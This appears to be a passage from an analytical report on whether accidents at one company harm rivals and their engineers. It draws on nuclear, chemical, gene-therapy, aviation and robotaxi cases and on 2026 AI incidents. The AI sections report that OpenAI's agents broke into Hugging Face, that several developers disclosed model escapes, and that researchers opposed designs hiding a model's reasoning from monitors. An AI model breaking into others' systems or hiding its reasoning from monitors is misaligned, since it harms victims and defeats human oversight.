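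Shares in other American chemical companies were barely affected. After ten trading days, companies that used related chemicals were down 2.7% and the rest 1.7%. By the twentieth day both groups had recovered their losses. Kalra and colleagues think that investors sold partly because they did not yet know how bad the news was, and bought again as they learned more, including that no other company in the United States made the gas.

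Twenty trading days is too short a period to capture the disaster's effect on the law. In 1986 Congress required American plants to tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they kept. Investors seem to have expected such rules and to have distinguished between companies. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994), Blacconiere and Patten found that chemical companies that had disclosed more about their environmental record before the leak lost less market value after it.

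A single death did much more harm to gene therapy. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that he kept under control with diet and medicine. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him in September 1999 with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days after the injection.

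Investigators found that the researchers had broken the trial's own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted all the gene therapy trials at the university's institute. When federal officials asked about trials elsewhere that used the same kind of virus, researchers reported 691 serious adverse events. The rules required them to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Investors and drug companies left the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

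Gelsinger's death does not account for all eighteen years. Biotechnology shares crashed in 2000 with the rest of the technology market, and a few years later children in a French trial developed leukaemia from a different virus. Researchers would also have needed time to develop safer viruses even if he had lived. As at Three Mile Island, the accident happened in a field where people had promised more than they could yet deliver.

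### When rivals lose nothing

Airline crashes are the best place to look for competitive gain, because there are many of them and passengers can easily switch airlines. Bosch, Eckard and Singal examined share prices after crashes in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998). Other airlines' shares did better the more their routes overlapped with those of the airline that had the crash, which suggests that some of its passengers moved to them. Airlines with little overlap tended to lose value, a spillover that probably occurred because some people flew less.

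Who was at fault also matters. Mitchell and Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), found that an airline's share price fell after a crash only when the airline was to blame. Investors can make this distinction only if they learn the cause fairly quickly and believe the explanation. Independent investigators usually make this possible in aviation.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a very large failure may do little harm to a rival. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for about twenty months. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and by January 2020 it put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Over the same period, deliveries by Airbus, its only large competitor, rose from 800 to 863, and more people flew in 2019 than in any earlier year. Airbus might have gained more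 if it had not already had a backlog of several years.

Most of the other companies that lost money were Boeing's suppliers and customers. Firms that made parts for the MAX laid off workers, and airlines that had planned to fly it cancelled flights. A frontier developer's accident could likewise hurt the businesses that have built its models into their products, while leaving its competitors unharmed.

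An accident can benefit a company's rivals even if they win none of its customers. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, studied 25 oil companies after an Exxon tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill raised petrol prices, and investors apparently saw this as good news for Exxon's competitors, despite the prospect of new regulation.

Companies outside the industry may also gain from an accident. On the first trading day after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, an index of nuclear companies fell 7.7% while one of clean energy companies rose 4.6%, according to Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*. They found abnormal losses for nuclear utilities in Japan, France and Germany, but no clear effect in the United States. Germany's government announced within three days that it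 would reconsider nuclear power, so the difference between countries probably had more to do with politics than with reactor safety.

### What makes the harm spread

One company's accident seems more likely to harm its whole industry when the public cannot tell the companies apart or when they share the technology that failed, because outsiders then expect the same accident elsewhere. The harm also seems more likely to spread when customers can do without the whole industry, since they can leave it for a substitute instead of moving to a rival. Public dread of the kind of harm involved and a regulator that can impose rules on all the companies also seem to help the harm spread, by turning the accident into a political matter.

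The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Gelsinger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hard to tell apart | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Shared technology | Yes, closest at one builder's plants | Little | Yes | No |
| Substitutes for the industry | Coal | Few | Older treatments, for some patients | Few for long journeys |
| Dread | High | High | High | High |
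| One regulator for all | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Did rivals lose? | Yes, moderately | Briefly | Yes, for years | No |

Dread was high in all four cases, so it can't be enough by itself to harm a whole industry. Thousands died at Bhopal, but the other chemical companies recovered within a month. Shared technology and a common regulator match the outcomes better. But five conditions could explain almost any result in four cases, so we can't tell from these how much each condition matters.

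For frontier AI, the first condition makes spillover more likely in politics than in sales. Most people cannot tell which developer has the better sandbox, and four leading companies disclosed similar failures in 2026, which makes it harder for any of them to present itself as the exception. People already object to the industry as a whole. The Decoder's *Americans would rather live next to a nuclear plant* reports a Gallup poll from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre near their homes, while 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Large business customers can compare suppliers more easily and ask for evidence before they sign a contract. If investors rewarded chemical companies for disclosure, they may do the same for AI companies.

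An AI accident may or may not involve technology that other developers share. Developers build their models with broadly similar methods, and Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that the usual training techniques have many of the same weaknesses. If a model did great harm because its training had gone wrong in a way nobody could detect, every developer would have to ask whether its own models might do the same. A forgotten connection in a badly configured sandbox is closer to an airline's maintenance error. The company responsible would also have to establish which kind of failure it was, because AI has no independent investigator with a reputation like that of aviation's investigators.

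Customers' reliance on AI is mostly a reason to expect competitors to gain from one developer's accident. A business that stops trusting one developer's model can often switch to another's in days or weeks, and will usually find that easier than going back to doing the work by hand. Utilities in 1979 could more easily do without nuclear power, because many didn't need the extra electricity and those that did could build a coal plant. Demand matters as much as the number of alternatives, since an industry with growing demand can survive a scandal that would finish one whose customers were already leaving. If demand for AI fell sharply for some other reason, the next accident would do the industry more harm.

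Data centres are the exception because, like reactors, they are large, visible and near people's homes, and the people who can block them are often not the people who use them. Opponents in the Gallup poll already objected to them over water, energy, pollution and utility bills, and an accident could lead others to join them.

The evidence on dread is mixed. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) found that people want strict regulation of hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. It also found that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology alarms people more than a large one in a familiar technology, because they take it as a sign of worse to come. Three Mile Island was one of its main examples. An AI system that escaped human control would fit this description almost exactly. But many people use a chatbot every day, whereas very few ever used a reactor. That makes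 AI more like cars or aircraft, whose accidents people have come to accept. An AI company could therefore lose the public's trust over a break-in at a power grid but keep it after a chatbot gave bad medical advice, even if the advice did more harm in total.

No regulator can yet halt all frontier developers in the United States the way the NRC could shut down reactors or the FDA could stop trials, so this condition points against spillover for now. That could change quickly, because a major accident is the sort of event that leads a legislature to create such a regulator. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of AI data centres until new protective laws were in place, with no exception for careful companies.

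Governments are less likely to impose a single set of rules on all AI companies if AI is too varied for the same rules to fit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and discusses the objection that AI has uses throughout the economy while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies would not carry over. The objection also has some force for civilian accidents. After a disaster in a hospital, a government might restrict medical AI and leave coding assistants alone. It would probably impose broader restrictions if the cause lay in how companies train or contain their most capable models, since hospitals, banks and programmers all use the same few models.

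In this report's first example, an accident costs the other AI companies $120 billion. If those companies were together worth $3 trillion, that would be 4% of their value, the same percentage that the average utility lost in the five weeks after Three Mile Island. The assumption is therefore reasonable for an accident that people blame on the technology. A fall like the one after Bhopal would reduce the companies' value by $50–80 billion within two weeks, but they would recover all of it by the end of the month, so they would have hardly any reason to pay for one another's safety. After an accident like Boeing's, the other companies might gain value.

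## What AI's own accidents have done to AI companies

The longest record of accidents at AI companies comes from self-driving cars. Two leading developers, Uber and Cruise, gave up building them after an Uber car killed a pedestrian and a Cruise car badly injured another. A third developer, Waymo, kept growing.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during tests, and the person in the driver's seat was looking at her phone.

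After the crash, Uber took its cars off public roads for nine months and closed its test operation in Arizona. Toyota and two other companies still invested $1 billion in its self-driving unit in April 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit over to a start-up called Aurora, at a reported value of about $4 billion. By then the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber badly needed to stop losing money, so the crash explains only part of that decision.

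The crash did affect other companies. Toyota paused its own road tests, and AAA, an American motoring club, found that the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car had risen from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring. Waymo, Google's sister company, carried on. Nine days after Herzberg's death it announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguars, and that December it began charging passengers for rides in and around Tempe.

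On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying among other reasons that the company had withheld video of the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise and General Motors concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told them what it showed. Within three months of the accident, Cruise had withdrawn all its driverless cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its fines and reported settlement with the woman came to roughly $10–14 million, about a thousandth of the $10 billion or more that General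 Motors had spent on the company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

By then, most of that competition came from Waymo. After the Cruise accident, a California regulator briefly held up Waymo's expansion and a crowd in San Francisco burned one of its cars, but the company kept its permits. It grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 50,000 a year later and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

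This looks like a competitive gain for Waymo, although it might have won anyway. Waymo was probably ahead of Uber before the Tempe crash, and both Uber and General Motors had spent heavily on cars that earned very little. The accidents may only have hastened decisions that the two companies would later have had to make for financial reasons. The public also seems to have become harder to frighten, since AAA's measure of fear of self-driving cars was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024, after the Cruise accident.

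California licensed each self-driving car company separately, so it could suspend Cruise without stopping Waymo, and passengers could see whose name was on the car. Frontier AI developers do not need a comparable licence, and the victim of a rogue agent may not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first.

### Revenue and valuations after July 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody can use an event study to measure what the break-in cost them. The nearest substitutes for share prices are the companies' revenue and the prices investors offered for a stake.

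Companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was almost $50 billion for September, less than it had earlier indicated, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say* describes OpenAI's search for new investors and gives an earlier revenue figure for Anthropic. *The AI industry's week from hell* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) reports Anthropic's revenue for October, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) covers the company's first day on the stock market.

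| Date (2026) | Figure | Unnamed sources? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic's annualised revenue: about $65 billion | Yes |
| September | OpenAI's annualised revenue: almost $50 billion | Yes, one person |
| October | Anthropic's annualised revenue: $81 billion | No |
| October | Valuation OpenAI was seeking: over $1.4 trillion | Yes, two people |
| 19 November | Anthropic's market value: $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion with shares and options promised to staff | No |

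The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. OpenAI subtracts its partners' share of sales, and it accuses Anthropic of counting the full value of the Anthropic sales that cloud providers make. This accounting difference matters less for the trend at each company. According to one unnamed person, OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI also said that customers were using its models more, but it had just cut the prices of its cheaper models, so the extra use is weak evidence of trust.

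Nothing here suggests that customers left in large numbers, but such figures could easily hide a moderate loss. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about a quarter between July and October, or roughly 7.6% a month. If a company growing at that rate lost 5% of its business overnight, it would be back where it started after t months, where

0.95 × 1.076^t = 1,

which gives t ≈ 0.7, or about three weeks. Large customers also tend to sign long contracts, so some that wanted to leave in July could not have done so by October.

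AI companies' valuations fell during the autumn, but accidents seem to have had little to do with it. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped sharply on 5 November. Basu and Berkowitz blame slower revenue growth, the cost of computing and the falling market. They also report that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising.

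Anthropic's share sale then raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market debut, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. Buyers could have known since July that Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations, and its prospectus warned that AI might behave unpredictably. They evidently thought the risk worth taking, though not all of them were judging Anthropic's safety. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that funds that simply track a share index would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

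### Four crises in one month

The best-known account of the AI industry's troubles is *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026), which Axios published on 14 November. It describes political, financial, leadership and safety crises. Only the safety crisis is directly about accidents, so the other three support premise 3 only if accidents helped to cause them.

The political crisis consists largely of votes against data centres in the elections of 3 November. Pandey counts 40 defeats for data centres in 41 local votes. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports 44 new restrictions, nearly half of them in Ohio. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally by the election website Ballotpedia, in which data centres lost on 46 of the 47 measures decided during the year. The one exception in both Pandey's count and Ballotpedia's was Harwood, North Dakota,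 a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects.

These measures were local, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) suggests statewide bans. According to the article, at least six places banned construction and halted every planned facility. A narrower measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

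Voters' reasons were mostly local too. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Opposition was also strong before the break-in became known. Gallup had found 71% of Americans against a local AI data centre in March, and a Heatmap survey found 75% in August. Polls that ask different questions can easily differ by four points, so this gap is not evidence that the break-in turned people against data centres.

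The accidents may still have added to a general dislike of AI companies, but they were not its only cause. Basu (2026) argues in *AI's great divergence* that AI leaders destroyed trust and contributed to the revolt against data centres by alternating between promises of utopia and warnings of mass unemployment.

The financial crisis came mostly from the elections and from older worries about debt and returns. Basu and Berkowitz report that Nasdaq companies lost $2.5 trillion in value on 5 November, as investors considered what the Democrats' victory meant for data centres, and then recovered much of it. Part of that loss should count as a cost of the accidents if they won the Democrats many votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

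The leadership crisis was at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Its shares lost nearly 25% between late October and mid-November, according to Pandey. In that time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports about an affair raised national security concerns. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026), an analyst attributes the fall to uncertainty about a company built around one man. Shares in two competing chip makers, AMD and Broadcom, rose on the news, according to International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Shares Plunge Nearly 14% in Early Trading* (2026). Because Nvidia's losses followed a scandal about an executive, they are not evidence of what an unsafe model would cost a company.

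### Inquiries and opinion polls

The safety crisis is linked much more directly to accidents. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. However, Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If so, the break-in cannot have started the investigation, though it may have added to it.

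More is likely to follow in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Pandey says they plan to introduce many AI bills and call the industry's most powerful executives to testify. So far, the federal government has done very little. In October, after months of disclosures, the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* described a country further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier, and said investors were delighted.

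Public opinion changed more than policy did. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. But AI still ranked 22nd among 39 issues, about the same as crime. The post also cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop.

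Mowshowitz thinks that concern had been growing since the break-in and reached a tipping point in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI. This counts against premise 3, because people apparently paid more attention to one employee's warning about the future than to an accident that had already happened. A company can also frighten the public without having an accident. But Coxon's warning might have reached far fewer people if the summer had been quiet.

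Some of the alarm may have helped the companies. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that some experts and former officials think both companies used the alarm to present themselves as careful market leaders shortly before they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

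### OpenAI alone, or everyone?

Some of the consequences fell on OpenAI alone. Hawley's inquiry concerns OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It still kept competing, and had released a new version of Astra by 17 November. OpenAI has also put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*, but rising interest rates and unsettled markets would be enough to explain that delay.

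The political damage spread more widely. The Federal Trade Commission is looking at several developers, and voters who block a data centre do not distinguish between the company whose agents misbehaved and the others. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares, and that an open letter that week had called the listing a reckless attempt to gain power. Yet Anthropic raised more money than any company before it. So far, hostility seems to spread among frontier developers more readily than financial losses do.

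But OpenAI's accident is not a clean test of spillover, because that would need a competitor with no accident of its own, like the utilities whose reactors were working normally in March 1979. Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed escapes too. Pandey cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents between them. People who distrust Anthropic may be reacting to OpenAI's accident, to Anthropic's own, or to what its chief executive says about the dangers of AI.

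It is also unclear whether OpenAI's troubles benefited Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% from the second quarter to the third, much more slowly than in the previous quarter. A rush of customers away from OpenAI should have made growth speed up, unless something else was slowing it.

### Were these major accidents?

Measured by direct harm, the 2026 break-ins were minor. No deaths have been reported, and the known damage is mainly intrusions into other organisations' computers and some stolen data. Their effect on how the public and the state treat the industry is less clear. By November 2026 several inquiries were open and the public was warier, but federal policy had hardly changed. The break-ins may come to be seen as a major accident if Congress passes strict new rules in 2027 and lawmakers cite them as the reason.

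Premise 3, that major accidents affect the whole industry, is almost true by definition if an accident counts as major only when it changes how people treat the industry. Testing it properly means sorting accidents by the physical or financial harm they do, then looking at what happened to the other companies. On that basis, the 2026 incidents are small accidents with a noticeable political effect but no visible commercial effect.

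People inside the industry seem to regard AI's accidents so far as small. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from October, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. Many insiders expected one within six to twelve months. OpenAI said it does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. Executives who prepare for a revolt against the whole industry evidently take premise 3 seriously, though they may be wrong about how the public would react.

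The failures that may have looked like that accident for a few days in November can't be counted as AI accidents, because AI's role in them is only suspected. Banks, Microsoft and the National Security Agency suffered outages, and on 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all aircraft in the United States. The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* says that many of the failures were alleged to be linked to AI. Officials called them unrelated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), an opinion column whose author plainly doubts the officials' claim.

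We can still learn something about large accidents from a small one, because it shows whom people blame, whether customers can switch, and whether politicians distinguish between companies. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that customers will tolerate a lot if they are not the victims.

The reaction to an AI accident need not be proportional to the harm it does. Suppose that a strict AI law needs the support of half of Congress and starts with 20%. One accident raises support to 40%, and no law passes. A second accident of the same size raises it to 60%, and the law passes. Anyone who judged by laws alone would conclude that the first accident had no effect, even though it raised support as much as the second.

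Similarly, in the nuclear industry, an investor who judged the cost of a stuck valve by the near miss at the Davis-Besse plant would have badly underestimated the cost of the accident at Three Mile Island. The financial effects of the next serious AI accident should be easier to measure. Once Anthropic's shares have traded for a few months, an event study can show whether investors expect the company to lose or gain from another developer's accident.

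## What an accident does to the careers of engineers

An event study shows what an accident costs shareholders, but under premise 3 an accident also harms the people who work in the industry. They are not equally exposed. Some get the blame, many more worked at the same company but had nothing to do with the accident, and others only trained in the same field.

### People who get the blame

Courts sometimes send engineers to prison. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Two years later, American judges sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators about it, to seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sentenced two of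 them to prison.

But the people at Volkswagen had cheated deliberately, and prosecutors seldom pursue engineers for honest mistakes. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot whom they accused of deceiving regulators, and a jury acquitted him. After the Uber crash in Tempe, they charged the woman in the driver's seat, who got three years' probation, but none of the engineers who designed the software. An Indian court did convict seven managers over the Bhopal leak, 25 years later. An engineer whose agents break into another company's computers probably has little reason to fear prison unless she lies about it afterwards.

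After an accident, an engineer is more likely to lose her job or the right to do certain work. General Motors dismissed 15 employees in 2014 over a faulty ignition switch that killed more than a hundred people. James Wilson, who led the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, agreed in a settlement with the government not to lead such trials for five years.

Even then, a career may recover. Wilson's laboratory went on to develop viruses used in later gene therapies. Kyle Vogt resigned as Cruise's chief executive after the San Francisco accident and raised $150 million for a new robotics company within about six months. Bloomberg's *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* (2016) cites a study of American financial advisers who left a job because of their own misconduct. Other firms hired 44% of them within a year, often at about 10% less pay.

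AI companies can be quick to overlook alleged misconduct at a previous employer. In January 2026 the start-up Thinking Machines dismissed a senior researcher, reportedly for "unethical conduct". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had been planning for weeks to hire him and told its staff that it did not share the concerns. Nobody has made public what he allegedly did, so the case is weak evidence of how an employer would treat someone responsible for a serious accident.

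### Colleagues who had no part in it

People who did nothing wrong can lose pay too. In *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017) studied executives who had worked for a company before it misstated its accounts and who were not legally implicated. A large executive search firm gave them data on 2,034 executives who changed jobs, including their pay before and after the move. This let them compare executives who had such a company on their CV with others who had similar past pay and similar new jobs.

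Those who did earned less in the new job. Radical Compliance's *The Salary Penalty for Misconduct* (2018) puts the average penalty at 4.6%. It was 5.6% when the misstatement was no more than nine years old, and 9.9% for executives in finance jobs. On a salary of $175,000, a 5.6% penalty comes to $9,800 in the first year and about $143,000 over twelve years if the gap never closes. Bloomberg reports slightly different figures from an earlier article on the same data: an average penalty of 4%, 7% for women and 3% for men.

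The penalty can persist even after an employer confirms that a candidate is innocent. Groysberg and colleagues point out that an employer pays for its own background check and keeps the result to itself. If the check clears a candidate, the employer can still offer her less, because it knows that its competitors have not seen the result and may hesitate to hire her. This should matter less for a well-known AI researcher, because the few companies that compete for her already know her work.

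George Serafeim, who co-wrote the study, told Mic that finance staff suffer most after financial misconduct and that in Volkswagen's case "it would be engineers" (*Working at a scandal-plagued company costs women more than men, study finds*). That is a reasonable guess, but the study covers accounting and he had no data on engineers.

Other evidence suggests the opposite, at least for people who stay. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019), a preliminary paper, uses data from the job site Glassdoor to follow companies through scandals between 2013 and 2018. It excludes accounting fraud and product recalls to separate damage to reputation from damage to the underlying business. Job seekers became about 12% less likely to click on these companies' job advertisements. The companies then paid 2.7% more on average, and staff with advanced degrees earned 12–14% more than their peers elsewhere.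 Frontier developers employ many such people, so a developer with a bad reputation may have to pay its engineers more.

Engineers who dislike their employer's conduct can also go to a competitor. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes research on 735 large American companies. Employees tended to leave after regulators punished their company for misconduct, and to join cleaner companies in the same industry. For such engineers, an accident at one company is a reason to move, and it threatens their careers only if the rest of the industry suffers too.

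When a company collapses, even employees who had no part in the failure can lose their jobs, as happened at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. It had about 85,000 staff, 28,000 of them in the United States, when a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002. Some of its employees had shredded documents about Enron, a client whose accounts had turned out to be fraudulent. The firm stopped auditing public companies that summer, and nearly all its American staff had to find other work, though very few had ever dealt with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save their jobs.

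Many Andersen employees found work quickly, because companies still needed auditors. The remaining large firms took over whole offices along with their clients. Partners with their own money in the firm lost much of it, but what happened to everyone else's pay is less clear. The damage extended to employees of Andersen's former clients, who, according to Stanford GSB, began to fear for their jobs and demanded higher wages.

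Less skilled workers generally do worse. *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud* (Walsh, 2021) describes a study in which Jung Ho Choi and Brandon Gipper tracked 362,000 people who had worked at about 150 fraudulent companies. Walsh writes that these people lost on average 50% of their cumulative earnings over the next decade. That probably means half of one year's pay in total, since Choi and Gipper estimate that wages fell by 9%, and a 9% cut takes five or six years to add up to half a year's pay. The lowest-paid 90% bore most of the loss, because better-paid staff could more easily move to another place or industry.

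### Everyone trained in the field

If customers or governments turn against AI as a whole, changing employers won't help an engineer. The usual example is nuclear engineering, which lost students after Three Mile Island. The Scientist's *Undergraduate Enrollment Drop Threatens Nuclear Science* reports 2,095 undergraduates in 1977 and 1,001 in 1991. Degrees fell even further. The table combines *Nuclear engineering enrollments and degrees, 1979-1980*, a national survey, with later figures from ORISE, a research institute in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

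| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | – | Over 550 |
| 1978 | 777 | 487 |
| 1980 | 656 | 366 |
| 2001 | 120 | – |
| 2002 | – | 130 |
| 2012 | Over 600 | Over 300 |

The accident explains only part of the decline. Undergraduate numbers and master's degrees both peaked in 1977, two years before the accident. If the two sources counted degrees the same way, about a third of the fall in master's degrees between 1977 and 1980 had happened by 1978. Most people who took a bachelor's degree in 1980 had chosen their subject before the accident in March 1979. Reactor orders had collapsed by 1975, and students could see there would be fewer jobs.

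The accident probably did more to deter students who had not yet started. According to the National Academies' *The Status of U.S. Nuclear Engineering Education* (1990), Three Mile Island and the bad publicity after it apparently influenced many of them. Enrolment was already about 20% lower in 1980 than in 1978. But IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback* reports a much steeper fall in the 1990s, from 1,800 students in the last two undergraduate years in 1992 to just over 500 in 2000. (Its 1992 figure is hard to reconcile with The Scientist's for 1991, so the two probably counted different groups.) A fall that steep, more than a decade after the accident, must have had other important causes, including Chernobyl and a long period without new plants. Enrolment later recovered, and ORISE counted about 1,470 students in the last two undergraduate years in 2022.

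Falling enrolment does not prove that working engineers suffered, either. By 1990 the National Research Council expected a shortage of nuclear engineers within about five years, which would normally raise their pay. The stricter rules after Three Mile Island also created engineering work at existing plants. People who had hoped to design new reactors lost far more, because nobody was ordering any. After an AI accident, engineers might likewise find plenty of work maintaining and securing existing systems, but much less work training the next model, which now pays the most.

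### The cost of insisting on rigour

Trying to prevent an accident can damage a career as well. Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, two of the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, were right about the danger, and afterwards they told investigators that they had objected. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who soon left the company. Managers demoted McDonald, but put him in charge of redesigning the boosters after members of Congress protested.

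OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's account, in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, says the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI says they broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they were never told in writing what they had mishandled.

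The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired had been pressing it not to adopt designs that would hide a model's reasoning from its monitors. One of them, Korbak, was also the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI's statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints, mentions a further breach of trust that the researchers' open letter leaves out, but does not describe that breach.

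Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company must be able to protect its secrets, and caring about safety does not make an employee who leaks them a whistleblower. But Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside investigators. If so, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, make other engineers less likely to object to an unsafe test.

Dismissal doesn't have to end a career. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). By 2025 he was running an investment fund with more than $1.5 billion. Few people could repeat that, but a good AI researcher who loses one job can usually find another.

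Others, including David Robinson and Jacob Coxon, have left by choice. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI.

Such a resignation can be expensive, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares that become theirs only after months or years of further work. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left before his equity vested, about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested shares at risk if departing staff refused to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he put the shares at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public.

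Since January 2026, a California law has forbidden frontier developers to punish employees responsible for dealing with catastrophic risks for reporting one to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An engineer who reports that a sandbox filter is weak may struggle to show a danger that large, and the law does not appear to protect conversations with METR or a journalist.

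Weeks after Andersen's conviction, Congress also passed a law protecting employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That law may now help an Anthropic employee who believes the company has misled investors about safety. Both laws mainly let employees challenge a punishment after it happens, and the result may take years.

### Should the career argument move her?

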